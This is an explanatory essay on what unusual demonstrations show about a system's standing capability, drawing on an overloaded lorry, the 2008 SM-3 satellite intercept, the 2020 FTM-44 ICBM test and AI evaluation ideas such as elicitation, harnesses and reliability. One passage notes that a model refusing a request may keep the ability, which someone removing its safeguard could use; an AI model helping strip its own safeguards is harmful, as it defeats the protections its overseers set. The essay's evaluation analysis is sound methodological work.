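# What an unusual demonstration shows about a system's standing capability

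## What separates a single success from a standing capability?

A capability claim is a statement about what a system can do, for example that a crane can lift five tonnes or that a language model can find security flaws in software. The usual evidence is a demonstration, which is an observed success at a task under particular conditions, whether planned or improvised. Most demonstrations need little interpretation because the maker runs the product many times, in much the same way customers will. Interpretation is harder when somebody altered the system beforehand, arranged the surroundings for the occasion, or set a task the designers never had in mind. A well-known military example is the US Navy's destruction of a failing satellite in 2008 with an interceptor meant for ballistic missiles. Evaluators of AI systems now face this problem routinely.

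People mostly want to learn from a demonstration whether the system has a standing capability. This is an ability that the system keeps over time and can exercise reliably under stated conditions, without special preparation. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a thing can do something, but an everyday case is enough to show the main distinctions.

### A lorry over its rating

An imaginary lorry weighs 8 tonnes empty and is rated to carry 10 tonnes. One morning the owner fits new tyres, picks a flat road, loads 12 tonnes and delivers them without trouble.

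The trip proves that the lorry can carry 12 tonnes without immediately snapping an axle. But a haulier who says "this lorry carries 12 tonnes" when quoting for a year's contract means that it can do so regularly over that year, and one delivery is weak evidence for that.

Almost every goods vehicle in Britain carries a manufacturer's plate showing the maximum weights at which it is "designed to operate", according to the government guidance *HGV maximum weights* (2010) (an HGV is a heavy goods vehicle). The gross weight on the plate includes the lorry itself, so the invented lorry's plate would read 18 tonnes, and it made the 12-tonne trip at 20. *Vehicle weights explained*, a page on Northern Ireland's government website, nidirect, describes a vehicle's maximum authorised mass in terms of the load it can carry safely on the road. A rating is therefore the limit of what somebody is prepared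 to vouch for, and the breaking point lies some unknown distance beyond it. A system's design envelope is the range of tasks and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. The 12-tonne trip was out-of-envelope, whether or not the load arrived.

*HGV overloading* (2013), also British guidance, warns that overloaded lorries are less stable, harder to steer and slower to stop, and that their tyres can overheat, wear rapidly and burst. These problems have little chance to appear on a short, flat trip like this one, with new tyres and no child stepping into the road. The extra load also wears the road, which the owner never checks. *HGV maximum weights* repeats the usual assumption that structural road wear grows with the fourth power of axle weight. On that assumption, if both axles took their share of the extra load, the trip at 20 tonnes caused about 50% more wear than the same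 trip at 18.

The lorry might still be able to carry 12 tonnes all year, provided the roads are flat and the tyres are never more than three months old. That would be a standing capability, and a haulier in the Fens, where the land is flat, might pay for it. But a claim that the lorry has this capability is incomplete unless it states those conditions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on advanced AI that more than 100 experts helped to produce, likewise defines capabilities in its glossary as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

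Or suppose that the lorry would sag and wander at 12 tonnes in daily use, but that stiffer springs, which any dealer sells for a few hundred pounds, would fix this. Then the lorry has a latent capability, an ability that a system does not show as configured but would show after a known, affordable change. If the fix is a longer chassis and a third axle, it seems more accurate to say that the owner would be building a different lorry. The line between the two cases is not sharp, partly because some changes are affordable for an army but not for a greengrocer.

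Work outside the normal limits can also become a regular service. British law has special provisions that let vehicles exceed the usual 44-tonne limit when they move a large load that cannot be divided. Hauliers who do this for a living have a standing capability, and its stated conditions include all the special arrangements.

### Three departures from normal use

The trip differed from normal use in three ways. The new tyres changed the system, the flat road changed the surroundings, and the 12 tonnes put the task outside what the system was designed for. From here on, a modification is any change somebody makes to the system, its equipment or its surroundings for the demonstration.

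The three are worth separating because each raises a different question. If the system was changed, the success belongs to the altered lorry, and the question is whether other owners can make the same change, what it costs, and how long it lasts (new tyres wear out). If only the surroundings were special, the lorry is one anybody could buy, and the question is how often a buyer will meet a road like that one.

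A success on a task outside the design is harder to interpret, since everything else may have been ordinary but nobody has tested similar tasks. A success at 9 tonnes is good evidence about 9.5, because the makers tested loads on either side and know how the springs and brakes behave there. Nobody has done that work around 12 tonnes, so 12.5 might crack the axle.

One trip cannot separate the three. In ordinary service the lorry has run on new and worn tyres, on flat roads and hills, but never with more than 10 tonnes. At 12 tonnes, the owner has seen only one of the four combinations of tyre and road. The new tyres may have made all the difference or none. The simplest way to find out is to undo one change at a time, for instance by carrying the same load on the same kind of road with the old tyres, preferably on a private track.

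Unusual conditions can also make a task harder. If the lorry had hauled its 12 tonnes over a hill in snow on half-worn tyres, the owner could reasonably infer more from its success.

### The same departures in AI

AI has its own terms for the parts of a system that people can change. A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions, and most models today learn to do this from data. The weights are the numbers inside the model that are set during training and largely determine how it responds to an input. A prompt is the input itself, such as a question or a page of instructions. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data after the initial training, which changes the weights to adapt the model to a task or make it more useful in general.

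A harness, often called a scaffold, is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and repeated attempts. With a harness and tools such as a web browser or a way to run code, a model can work through a long task step by step, and is then called an AI agent. A safeguard is a tendency to refuse, a filter or an access limit that stops a model from using or sharing an ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks used to measure and compare systems.

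Elicitation means bringing out an ability a model already has, for example by rewording the prompt or allowing more computation for intermediate steps before the model answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing" a model's abilities after training, and "enhancing" could cover more than bringing out existing ones. Training that gives a model an ability it lacked is better called teaching, although it is often hard to tell from the outside whether an ability was taught or elicited.

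The lorry's three departures also apply to AI systems, with some complications. Fine-tuning clearly changes the system. A new harness is a less clear case, because it leaves the weights alone. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that a test of an agent tests the harness and model together. So a better harness changes the system if the claim is about the agent, but only the system's surroundings if the claim is about the model. Reports of AI results often switch between the two, so a reader has to check which one the claim concerns.

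A model's background conditions are everything evaluators set around it when they test it, including the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and any filters. Some of these are easy to overlook. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two companies can offer the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, because one allows shorter inputs or stores the weights at lower precision to save money.

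Safeguards are a special case among the background conditions, and they often work roughly like a lorry's legal weight limit. Heavy lorries in Britain carry a ministry plate showing this limit, in addition to the maker's plate. If the legal limit is lower than the design limit, the law forbids some loads that the lorry could carry. Similarly, a model that refuses a request may still have the ability to fulfil it, and someone who removes the safeguard can use that ability.

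The comparison is weakest on the design envelope. A chess program has a clear envelope, but a general-purpose model, which people use for everything from translation to programming, comes without a specified one. Bengio and colleagues observe that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way in which people might use such a system. Whether a given task lies outside the design is therefore partly a matter of judgement. A critic who dismisses a success as outside the envelope needs to give some account of where the envelope ends, and the developer cannot claim that it includes every task.

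### Two errors, and who pays for them

People misread unusual demonstrations either by crediting a system with more than it can repeat or by dismissing a success that anyone could readily repeat.

When a demonstration gets too much credit, the buyer typically suffers for it. The haulier who watches the 12-tonne delivery and signs a contract for 12 tonnes a day will end up with burst tyres, and perhaps without insurance, since insurers can refuse cover when an overloaded vehicle crashes. Buyers of AI agents face a similar risk. Anthropic contrasts tests designed to answer "Can we do this at all?" with tests designed to answer "Can we still do this reliably?", and the two can give very different impressions of the same agent. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, it will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but in all three only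 about 42% of the time. A seller who needs one success from three attempts will therefore almost always have one to show, while a customer who needs the agent to work three days in a row will be disappointed more often than not.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only slightly. Two benchmarks are limited evidence, and the study used a single harness for each, so another harness might have produced a more consistent agent. Still, the results make it risky to infer reliability from ability. The researchers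 also point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its operating range, which many buyers would prefer.

How serious the error is depends on whether a person supervises the system. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be a useful assistant when someone checks its output but unacceptable when it acts unattended.

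Evaluators can make the same mistake before any buyer is involved, by adjusting prompts and settings until a model does well on a set of questions and then reporting its score on those same questions. The score partly reflects the adjusting, as if the lorry's owner had tried a dozen tyre pressures on one stretch of road and reported only the best run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it advises evaluators to tune on 70 to 80% of the questions and hold back the rest for the final test.

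A success that depended on favourable conditions can still show a standing capability if those conditions are common. Dismissing the 12-tonne trip because the tyres were new and the road was flat usually looks cautious. But if every garage sells those tyres and half the county is flat, anyone can carry 12 tonnes tomorrow, and a bridge built on the assumption that nobody would is at risk.

In AI, the person on the bridge is often defending computer systems against attack. *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), official advice from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations that the most advanced models had already shown they could discover software vulnerabilities, and that attackers could exploit these faster and at greater scale than before. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in a post quoted by The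 Record, a cybersecurity news site, that AI would increasingly expose organisations that had not taken appropriate steps to protect themselves. Both centres add that defenders can use the same tools, so a defender who dismisses a demonstration may fail both to prepare for attacks and to adopt something useful.

Test results can also lead evaluators to dismiss abilities that a model has. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that without good elicitation, evaluators may underestimate abilities that a model does not display under default settings. Anthropic advises that when one of the most advanced models fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task itself is most likely faulty. For example, its instructions may leave out something that the grading requires.

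Buyers and defenders can rightly draw different conclusions from the same record. Suppose an agent breaks into a test network once in ten attempts. A company that wants to sell automated security testing has a poor product, because nine customers in ten get nothing. For a defender the same figure is alarming, at least where attackers can retry easily and unnoticed, because one success may be all they need. The right conclusion is less clear for governments. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk ineffective or unnecessary rules, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

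## What did two unusual firings of the SM-3 missile show?

The Standard Missile-3 (SM-3) is an interceptor that US Navy ships carry to shoot down ballistic missiles, which burn their engines for a few minutes and then coast through space towards a target. The SM-3 climbs above the atmosphere and releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with an infrared sensor and its own fuel. The kill vehicle steers into the incoming warhead's path and destroys it by collision. Aegis, the ship's radar and fire-control system, plans the shot and guides the missile for the first part of its flight. The Navy runs Aegis missile defence jointly with the Missile Defense Agency, the Pentagon branch that develops such systems.

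In February 2008 the Navy fired an SM-3 at a failing satellite, and in November 2020 it fired a later version at a mock intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Neither version was designed for its target, but both hit. The first shot is probably better evidence of something the Navy could do again, even though officials called it a one-off and called the second a milestone.

### A satellite full of frozen fuel

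USA-193 was a secret satellite belonging to the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs American spy satellites. It reached a low orbit in December 2006, and controllers lost contact with it soon afterwards. It would have fallen back to Earth within a couple of years if left alone. Such falls are common. Laura Grego (2011) writes in *The Anti-Satellite Capability of the Phased Adaptive Approach Missile Defense System* that 70 tons of debris drop out of orbit each year without casualties. Officials worried about this satellite because it had failed when new and still carried about 450 kg of hydrazine, a toxic propellant.

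The fullest insider account is an article by Nicholas Johnson, then NASA's chief scientist for orbital debris. Dwayne Day's *Burning Frost, the view from the ground* summarises and criticises it. The hydrazine was in a titanium tank, a type that routinely survives re-entry. Earlier tanks had come down empty or nearly empty, but engineers thought the fuel in this one had very likely frozen solid, which made its behaviour hard to calculate. The tank could land anywhere between 58.5 degrees north and 58.5 degrees south, where most people live. If it leaked, the gas could injure people nearby or, at high concentrations, kill them. Johnson wrote that NASA had never calculated such a high casualty risk for a falling spacecraft or rocket body.

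Not everyone believed that this was the real reason. Ivan Oelrich of the Federation of American Scientists, interviewed for Physics World's *US missile strikes stricken satellite*, pointed out that American industry makes 16 million kg of hydrazine a year and moves it in trucks. He saw the operation as publicity for missile defence, and perhaps as an answer to China, which had destroyed one of its own satellites the year before. Johnson replied that NASA's concern about the tank dated from 2007, and that he had never heard another motive in any classified meeting. This section doesn't try to settle the dispute, because the motive doesn't affect what the missile could do.

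The planners had little time. The National Reconnaissance Office approached the military in early December 2007, when it expected the satellite to re-enter in about three months, and President Bush heard the options on 8 January 2008. Three days later, the Missile Defense Agency gave Sandia National Laboratories nine days to work out where to strike the satellite. According to Sandia Lab News' *Hitting a bullet with a bullet*, a team of six ran hundreds of simulated impacts, using every processor of what had recently been the world's second-fastest supercomputer. The general in charge also wanted the space shuttle Atlantis to land before the strike created debris, which left a window from 18 February until early March.

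According to the Missile Defense Agency's *One-Time Mission*, engineers changed the Aegis system, checked the changes, modified three SM-3s and delivered them to the ships. A Navy training centre wrote a new curriculum and sent instructors to sea. The cruiser Lake Erie, which had more experience of such intercepts than any other Navy ship, would shoot. The destroyer Decatur sailed as backup, and a third ship, Russell, waited in Pearl Harbor in case either broke down. The agency says Aegis was chosen largely because it had hit ballistic missiles in 13 of 15 attempts.

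Lake Erie fired a single missile at 10:26 p.m. Washington time on 20 February, hours after Atlantis landed, and hit the satellite about four minutes later. General James Cartwright, who had announced the operation, gave a height of 210 km and a combined speed of 35,000 km/h, or nearly 10 km a second. Most later accounts put the height at about 240 km. Cartwright initially thought it 80 to 90% likely that the missile had struck the fuel tank, and the Missile Defense Agency says later analysis confirmed that all the hydrazine was destroyed. The Secure World Foundation, a group that studies space security, counts 174 pieces of trackable debris in its fact sheet *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024).

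The planners had prepared for possible failure. Two more modified missiles were ready, and a team of 90 people with four transport aircraft stood by in case the tank came down intact.

### What engineers had to change

Little public information is available about the modifications, but it suggests they were mostly to software. Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubts that the changes were significant. She suspects that engineers gave the missile's sensor the infrared appearance of a satellite and removed any instruction to ignore satellites. Cartwright told reporters that the physical changes were instrumentation, which Grego takes to mean equipment for recording the event. General Henry Obering, who headed the Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate hearing that April that a couple of weeks of analysis had shown that three American missile defence systems could be modified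 to shoot down the satellite, and that Aegis was the easiest to modify.

So the firing departed from normal use in the same three ways as the lorry. Engineers had altered the system, the task was out-of-envelope, and the conditions were special. The Navy tracked the satellite for days, picked the moment and the patch of sky, and waited out rough seas. Using ships helped a great deal because the satellite's path over the ground shifted daily, and a ship could move to meet it or a second ship could take the next day's shot.

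Most of these conditions would also be present in a real attack on a satellite, so they are not a reason to discount the result. Grego notes that a satellite in low orbit typically passes over a given region twice a day, on a path that ground stations can measure accurately, so the attacker can plan ahead and shoot as often as necessary. The exception is preparation time, because an attacker in a crisis might not have six weeks.

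### A one-time mission or a latent weapon?

The official U.S. position was that the country had carried out a single safety operation and had not acquired an anti-satellite weapon. The Missile Defense Agency calls it a "one-time" mission. Johnson added that the modifications were temporary and that the Navy did not extend them to the rest of the fleet. He argued that nobody develops a major new weapon with no preparation and a two-month deadline. He also considered the SM-3 "completely inadequate" as an anti-satellite weapon because of its limited flight performance.

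The deadline supports a different conclusion just as well. Day replies that if engineers could develop and install the changes so quickly, they could do it again. A second attempt should be cheaper, since the software, the training course and the analysis now exist. In its own description of the event, the agency praises the crews for a calm that made the operation seem routine and presents Aegis as on station and ready to fire, which does not quite fit the label "one-time".

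Secure World Foundation points out that an adversary cannot check whether other SM-3s have had the same change as the three missiles, which it describes, quoting a press report, as a "one-time software modification". New code in a sealed missile would not show up in photographs, as a bigger booster or a larger radar probably would. This is not evidence that the Navy has altered more missiles, but outsiders cannot verify the official assurance, so they have to plan for the possibility that it is wrong or will stop being true. Grego wrote in 2011 that the modification reportedly would not become a standard option. She also found no formal US policy against making it one, and expected other countries to assume that any Aegis interceptor could receive it.

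Both arguments rest on the close technical similarity between missile defence and anti-satellite weapons. Interceptors like the SM-3 meet warheads in the middle of their flight, at speeds and altitudes comparable to those of satellites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* lists rocket motors, guidance, navigation and control among the shared parts, and adds that the industrial base is largely the same. As early as May 1963, the US military used a modified Nike Zeus, an anti-missile weapon, to make a successful close intercept of a rocket stage in orbit, and it went on to build anti-satellite programmes from missile defence technology.

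Critics therefore describe the SM-3's ability against satellites as latent. Secure World Foundation uses the word for both the SM-3 and the larger ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, and the foundation's *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* (Brett, 2026) repeats the judgement. Grego objects to the word because Burnt Frost clearly demonstrated the ability. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different missiles. The three modified missiles had the ability, and one of them used it, while an ordinary SM-3 in a launch tube has only a latent capability because it would first need the same, apparently cheap, change. The Federation of American Scientists uses the word more loosely, to mean that a country that can build interceptors has a latent capability to build anti-satellite weapons. That is a much weaker claim, because a development programme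 takes years and can fail.

### How high could it reach?

Johnson's remark about flight performance is the official side's best argument. USA-193 was unusually low because it was already falling, and most satellites fly well above 240 km.

Grego makes a rough estimate of the greatest height an interceptor can reach by assuming that it spends all its speed on climbing. Its kinetic energy when the engine stops then equals the potential energy it gains on the way up:

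v²/2 = GM/R − GM/(R + h)

Here v is the speed at burnout, the moment the engine stops, G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, and h is the height. The early SM-3s, known as Block IA and IB, have a reported burnout speed of 3.0 to 3.5 km/s, which gives a height of roughly 500 to 700 km. Grego settles on about 600 km and concludes that these missiles can reach relatively few satellites. Day is more pessimistic and thinks the missile could not have gone much higher than it did. By either estimate, the 2008 version was a poor weapon against satellites in general, and Johnson was largely right about it.

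The next model, the SM-3 Block IIA, is faster, with an estimated speed of 4.5 to 5.5 km/s. The same formula gives it a maximum altitude of about 1,200 to 2,000 km. Grego estimates that the lower speed is enough to reach the vast majority of satellites in low Earth orbit, and the higher speed enough to reach all of them. The number of ships has also grown. Grego counted 21 that could have made the 2008 shot, whereas the Missile Defense Agency expected to have 56 equipped for missile defence by the end of fiscal year 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025).

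But Secure World Foundation's list of American anti-satellite tests ends with Burnt Frost, so a claim about the Block IIA at 1,000 km rests on physics and on one hit by an older missile at about a quarter of that height. New evidence is unlikely, because the United States pledged in 2022 to stop destructive tests of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists essay argues that such tests are unnecessary, since a country can validate the ability through missile intercepts and simulation. That seems plausible for the collision itself, but it is less reassuring for the new software, which would not have been tested against a real satellite before its first use.

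### An easier target than a missile

Supporters of missile defence could cite Burnt Frost as a success, but Oelrich argued that hitting the satellite was easier than the job the SM-3 was built for. In Physics World he described a target between a minivan and a small school bus in size, and high enough for engineers to forecast its path accurately. An enemy's missile is smaller, and the defender doesn't know in advance when it will arrive. Grego adds that it may release decoys, which travel with the warhead in the vacuum of space and may look the same to the defender's sensors.

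Cartwright, by contrast, called the technical difficulty significant. The two men may have been judging different things. It was hard to prepare a missile in a few weeks to hit an unfamiliar target at such closing speeds, and to hit its fuel tank rather than just any part of the satellite. Doing this reflects well on the engineers, but it doesn't make the satellite a demanding substitute for a warhead.

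Oelrich wanted to show that the claims for missile defence were inflated, and he was right about that. Hitting a large object at a time and place known in advance cannot show that Aegis copes with surprise or decoys. But the ease of the shot makes the anti-satellite ability more credible. Hitting an easy target depends less on luck, so a second attempt on a similar satellite would probably succeed too, especially with a missile that had already hit 13 of 15 harder targets.

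Burnt Frost is therefore good evidence of a latent capability against satellites in very low orbits, given weeks of notice. The known change was small, and engineers could repeat it at little cost. The Navy has not shown that it can do the same at short notice, at higher altitudes, or against several satellites in quick succession. Grego has described this last case, a "sweep" by many ships at once, only as a possibility.

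### A hit on a mock ICBM

The second firing, Flight Test Aegis Weapon System-44 (FTM-44), took place on 16 November 2020. The details come mainly from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's announcement, *U.S. successfully conducts SM-3 Block IIA Intercept Test* (2020). Engineers had built the Block IIA to stop intermediate-range missiles, a class below ICBMs. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to find out before the end of 2020 whether it could feasibly stop an ICBM as well. The pandemic delayed the test from May.

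The scenario was the defence of Hawaii. A crew launched the target from Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands towards the open ocean north-east of Hawaii, where the destroyer John Finn was waiting. Satellites and other sensors tracked the target, and a command network combined their data and sent it to the ship. The ship's crew used this data, rather than the ship's own radar, to aim and fire, an arrangement called "engage on remote". The missile corrected its course as it flew.

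This was the hard part, as Vice Admiral Jon Hill, the Missile Defense Agency's director, explained three days later (Burgess 2020, *MDA Admiral*). Few sensors cover that stretch of the Pacific, so the estimate of the target's position drifted. By the time the kill vehicle's own sensor could detect the target, the vehicle had to use four small rockets that fire sideways to correct a large error. The hit is good evidence that the Block IIA can recover from poor tracking, and a test with perfect data would have shown less about that ability.

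In other respects the test was easy. The announcement describes the target as "threat-representative". *Missile Defense System*, part of the fiscal year 2021 annual report by the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), calls it "a simple ICBM". The two descriptions are compatible if the threat is a basic missile from a country new to building ICBMs. The target released no decoys or other countermeasures. Hill later said that the crew had manoeuvred the ship to maximise the probability of a kill, according to USNI News' *MDA* (2021). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the test took place "under highly favorable conditions", according to Defense News' *Congressional watchdog concerned over using US Navy interceptor for homeland missile defense* (2021).

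A destroyer defending Hawaii against a real attack could not count on those conditions. It might be in the wrong place when the enemy launched, and the enemy would have good reason to add decoys. In Burnt Frost, unlike FTM-44, the favourable conditions were part of the task.

### How much the officials claimed

Hill was enthusiastic but fairly careful. In the announcement he said the agency had demonstrated that the ship and missile "can defeat an ICBM-class target", and called this a step towards determining whether the combination was feasible as one layer of a homeland defence. The following May he described it as a first test of whether the idea was feasible. Supporters went a little further. *Successful SM-3 weapons test offers missile defense opportunity* (Defense News, 2020), which welcomed the result, said the United States had demonstrated "an ability to destroy" an ICBM. That is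 true of the test, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the country had a standing capability.

DOT&E claimed less in *Aegis BMD*, a chapter of its report for fiscal year 2020. It recorded the hit and left the assessment to a separate report, completed in June 2021. In the same chapter, DOT&E said it could not assess the SM-3's reliability with confidence because it lacked ground tests that simulated flight conditions. It had less confidence in simulations of raids, meaning attacks by several missiles at once, because there had been no live firings against raids to check them against. It also reported that the Missile Defense Agency had found an error in one of the models it used to simulate the Block IIA and had to repeat those runs, and that the Block IIA had missed in two earlier flight tests, once because of an operator's mistake.

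The hit did not change DOT&E's overall rating. For fiscal year 2021, which included FTM-44, DOT&E credited the defence of the American homeland to a different system, the ground-based interceptors. It credited the regional systems, including Aegis, only against small numbers of medium- and intermediate-range missiles with ranges under 4,000 km, and against raids of short-range ones. An ICBM flies much further than 4,000 km. DOT&E evidently took the test to show only what happened in the Pacific that day, at least when assessing what the country's defences could do.

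### What it would take to repeat the test in earnest

For FTM-44, Lockheed Martin engineers updated the Aegis system on John Finn to work with the Block IIA and adapted it to identify and intercept an ICBM, according to Shephard Media's *MDA completes ‘first of a kind’ ICBM missile defence test*. The public accounts describe no special change to the missile, so it appears that the Navy could put the same software on other destroyers and repeat the shot, as with the satellite.

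The agency's own plans suggest that putting a ship in the right place would not be enough. Defense News reported that the GAO had found documents in which the agency planned to develop and buy an upgraded Block IIA specifically for homeland defence. Hill identified another gap when he responded to the GAO's criticism, in remarks carried by Defense Daily. The commander responsible for defending North America could not track threats that an Aegis ship could detect, because nobody had connected the regional systems to the homeland one.

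Another test like FTM-44 would need a destroyer with the right software, a missile, a target and a clear stretch of ocean, but a defence that works at any time would need a better missile, new connections between command systems, and evidence about decoys and raids. Some of those changes are known, but it is not obvious that they are affordable, so "latent capability" fits FTM-44 less well than it fits Burnt Frost. The test did show for the first time that the Block IIA is fast and agile enough to hit an ICBM-class target.

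### Later tests, and a war

In 2021 the Missile Defense Agency was planning a second test against an ICBM target, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Planning Second Test of SM-3 IIA Against ICBM Target* (2021). DOT&E lists no such test for fiscal years 2022 or 2025. The Block IIA firings it describes were at medium-range targets. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for 2022 records one in April of that year, and two years later DOT&E credited the missile with intercepting a target that used countermeasures. In December 2024 a crew on Guam hit another medium-range target with a Block IIA. These results strengthen the case for the missile in its intended role, but they are only indirect evidence that it can intercept ICBMs, which arrive faster.

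DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its report for fiscal year 2025, still credits homeland defence to the ground-based interceptors and keeps the 4,000 km limit for demonstrated regional defence. Its table of each system's purpose now gives Aegis a role against "a limited number" of long-range missiles, which the 2021 table did not, but DOT&E's list of demonstrated abilities does not yet include that role. The report also repeats a complaint DOT&E has made since 2022, that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than to be operationally realistic, a description that fits FTM-44 well.

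Aegis has also gone beyond its design in combat, when its destroyers fired at Iranian missiles during the attacks on Israel in 2024 and 2025. Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2025), then head of the Missile Defense Agency, told a Senate subcommittee that Aegis had shown operational capability "outside its design requirements", and that the older Block IA and IB missiles had shown "excess capabilities". Success in combat is in principle much better evidence than success in a test, because the enemy chooses the time and has no reason to make the shot easy. But Collins was speaking for his own agency's programmes, and he did not specify in his statement which requirements Aegis had exceeded or how often.

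## What does it mean to say that a system can do something?

Vice Admiral Hill's "can defeat" and the Pentagon test office's unchanged rating could both be right about the 2020 intercept, because "can" sometimes refers to what happened on one occasion and sometimes to a lasting feature of a system.

The past tense makes it easy to confuse doing something once with having a general ability to do it. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis discuss the sentence "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night", which on one common reading is true only if Luc did lift it. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) imagines a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke. The player can argue that he was able to hit it on that throw because he did hit it, and it is hard to disagree, even though he can't hit it reliably. *Ability and Possibility* traces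 many problems of the classical analysis of ability to this kind of case, since on that analysis even an accidental success proves the ability.

### Generic ability and competence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes a specific ability, which requires the opportunity to act, from a general ability, which does not. Its example is a tennis player who has everything she needs to serve when she stands at the service line with a racket and ball. At home without a racket she cannot serve, but she still has the general ability because she has the training and has served many times.

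Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They draw on philosophers' work on human abilities without assuming that a model is an agent, and they use "generic" where the encyclopedia uses "general". A demonstration shows at most that the system had the specific ability at the time. A standing capability is a kind of generic ability, and observers have to infer it.

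A generic ability can still be narrow. Suppose the tennis player can serve only on a well-kept court in still air. Her ability is generic because she has it even while asleep. The philosopher Simon Kittle would also call it local, because she can exercise it in only a few kinds of circumstances. The lorry that carries 12 tonnes only on flat roads has a local ability too.

Harding and Sharadin also rely on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is having an ability, and performance is successfully showing it. Their running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He keeps that competence even when he makes mistakes because he is distracted or the light is bad. A language model can similarly fail a question under one prompt and answer it under another.

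To say what an AI system can do, evaluators have to decide what counts as the system and what counts as background conditions. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt and the rule for choosing a token from the scores. They admit that this is largely a convention, though it suits evaluators, who often change these conditions while keeping the model's weights the same.

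### The orthodox analysis

If a model can fail at a task under bad conditions and still be able to do it, it seems natural to look for good conditions. On what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. They believe most people who build and test models use this analysis.

The word "reliably" excludes flukes. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer that a real language model has given, including a perfect law exam, but that chance does not mean it knows any law. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, expresses the same idea with two thresholds on the probability of success. A task is effectively impossible for the model if the probability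 is below a tiny value ε, and the model can solve it reliably if the probability is above a higher value δ. One success is strong evidence that the probability is not below ε, but weak evidence that it is above δ.

The problem with the orthodox analysis is that how the model succeeds makes no difference. Kevin might have seen every test vase before and remembered its label. Harding and Sharadin report a similar case involving GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Researchers testing its grasp of cause and effect found that it had largely memorised one of the standard sets of test questions. Or Kevin might sort the vases by how worn they look, and succeed because all the forgeries happen to be worn. BERT, an early language model, did something similar on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that three crude rules largely explained its high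 scores, including one that accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the rules gave wrong answers, the scores fell.

Requiring reliable success only under "some set of background conditions" also places no limit on how much help an evaluator may give. If every prompt contains the full solution, any model that can copy text will succeed reliably. By the same standard, an interceptor can defeat ICBMs if it regularly hits one under any conditions, however contrived, such as when the target broadcasts its own position.

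Some assistance is harmless, and testers can measure its effect. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes three scores for a task that depends on earlier steps. "Natural capability" is the model's success rate without help on those steps, "intrinsic capability" is its rate when testers supply the correct results of those steps, and "resilience capability" is its rate when they supply false ones. Suppose a model has to read two figures off a chart and compare them. If it succeeds 30% of the time unaided and 90% of the time when given the figures, it can compare numbers well but is probably poor at reading charts. Someone who saw only the assisted result might think the model could do the whole task that well.

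### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin think an account of capability has to meet three requirements. It should treat more reliable success as stronger evidence of the ability. It should separate having an ability from showing it, so that a model does not count as losing the ability whenever someone words a prompt badly. And it should explain why accidental successes are not evidence, and help evaluators find them.

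Their proposal adds a condition to the orthodox analysis. A model can do a task if, under some background conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that the model succeeds when it "tries". They mean only that an explanation in terms of this goal predicts the model's behaviour better than the alternatives do, and they leave open whether this really counts as trying.

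The test for trying is to change the input and see what happens. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the model gives a different output when something relevant to the task changes, and the same output when something irrelevant changes. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with the sum 23 + 34. A model might give the correct answer, 57, in response to any of three prompts:

| What the prompt contains | If 23 becomes 24 | If the wording changes but the sum does not | Is the model trying to add? |
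|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| An order to answer 57 to everything, then the question | 57 | 57 | No |
| An order to give a random number between 50 and 60, then the question | Probably another number | Probably another number | No |

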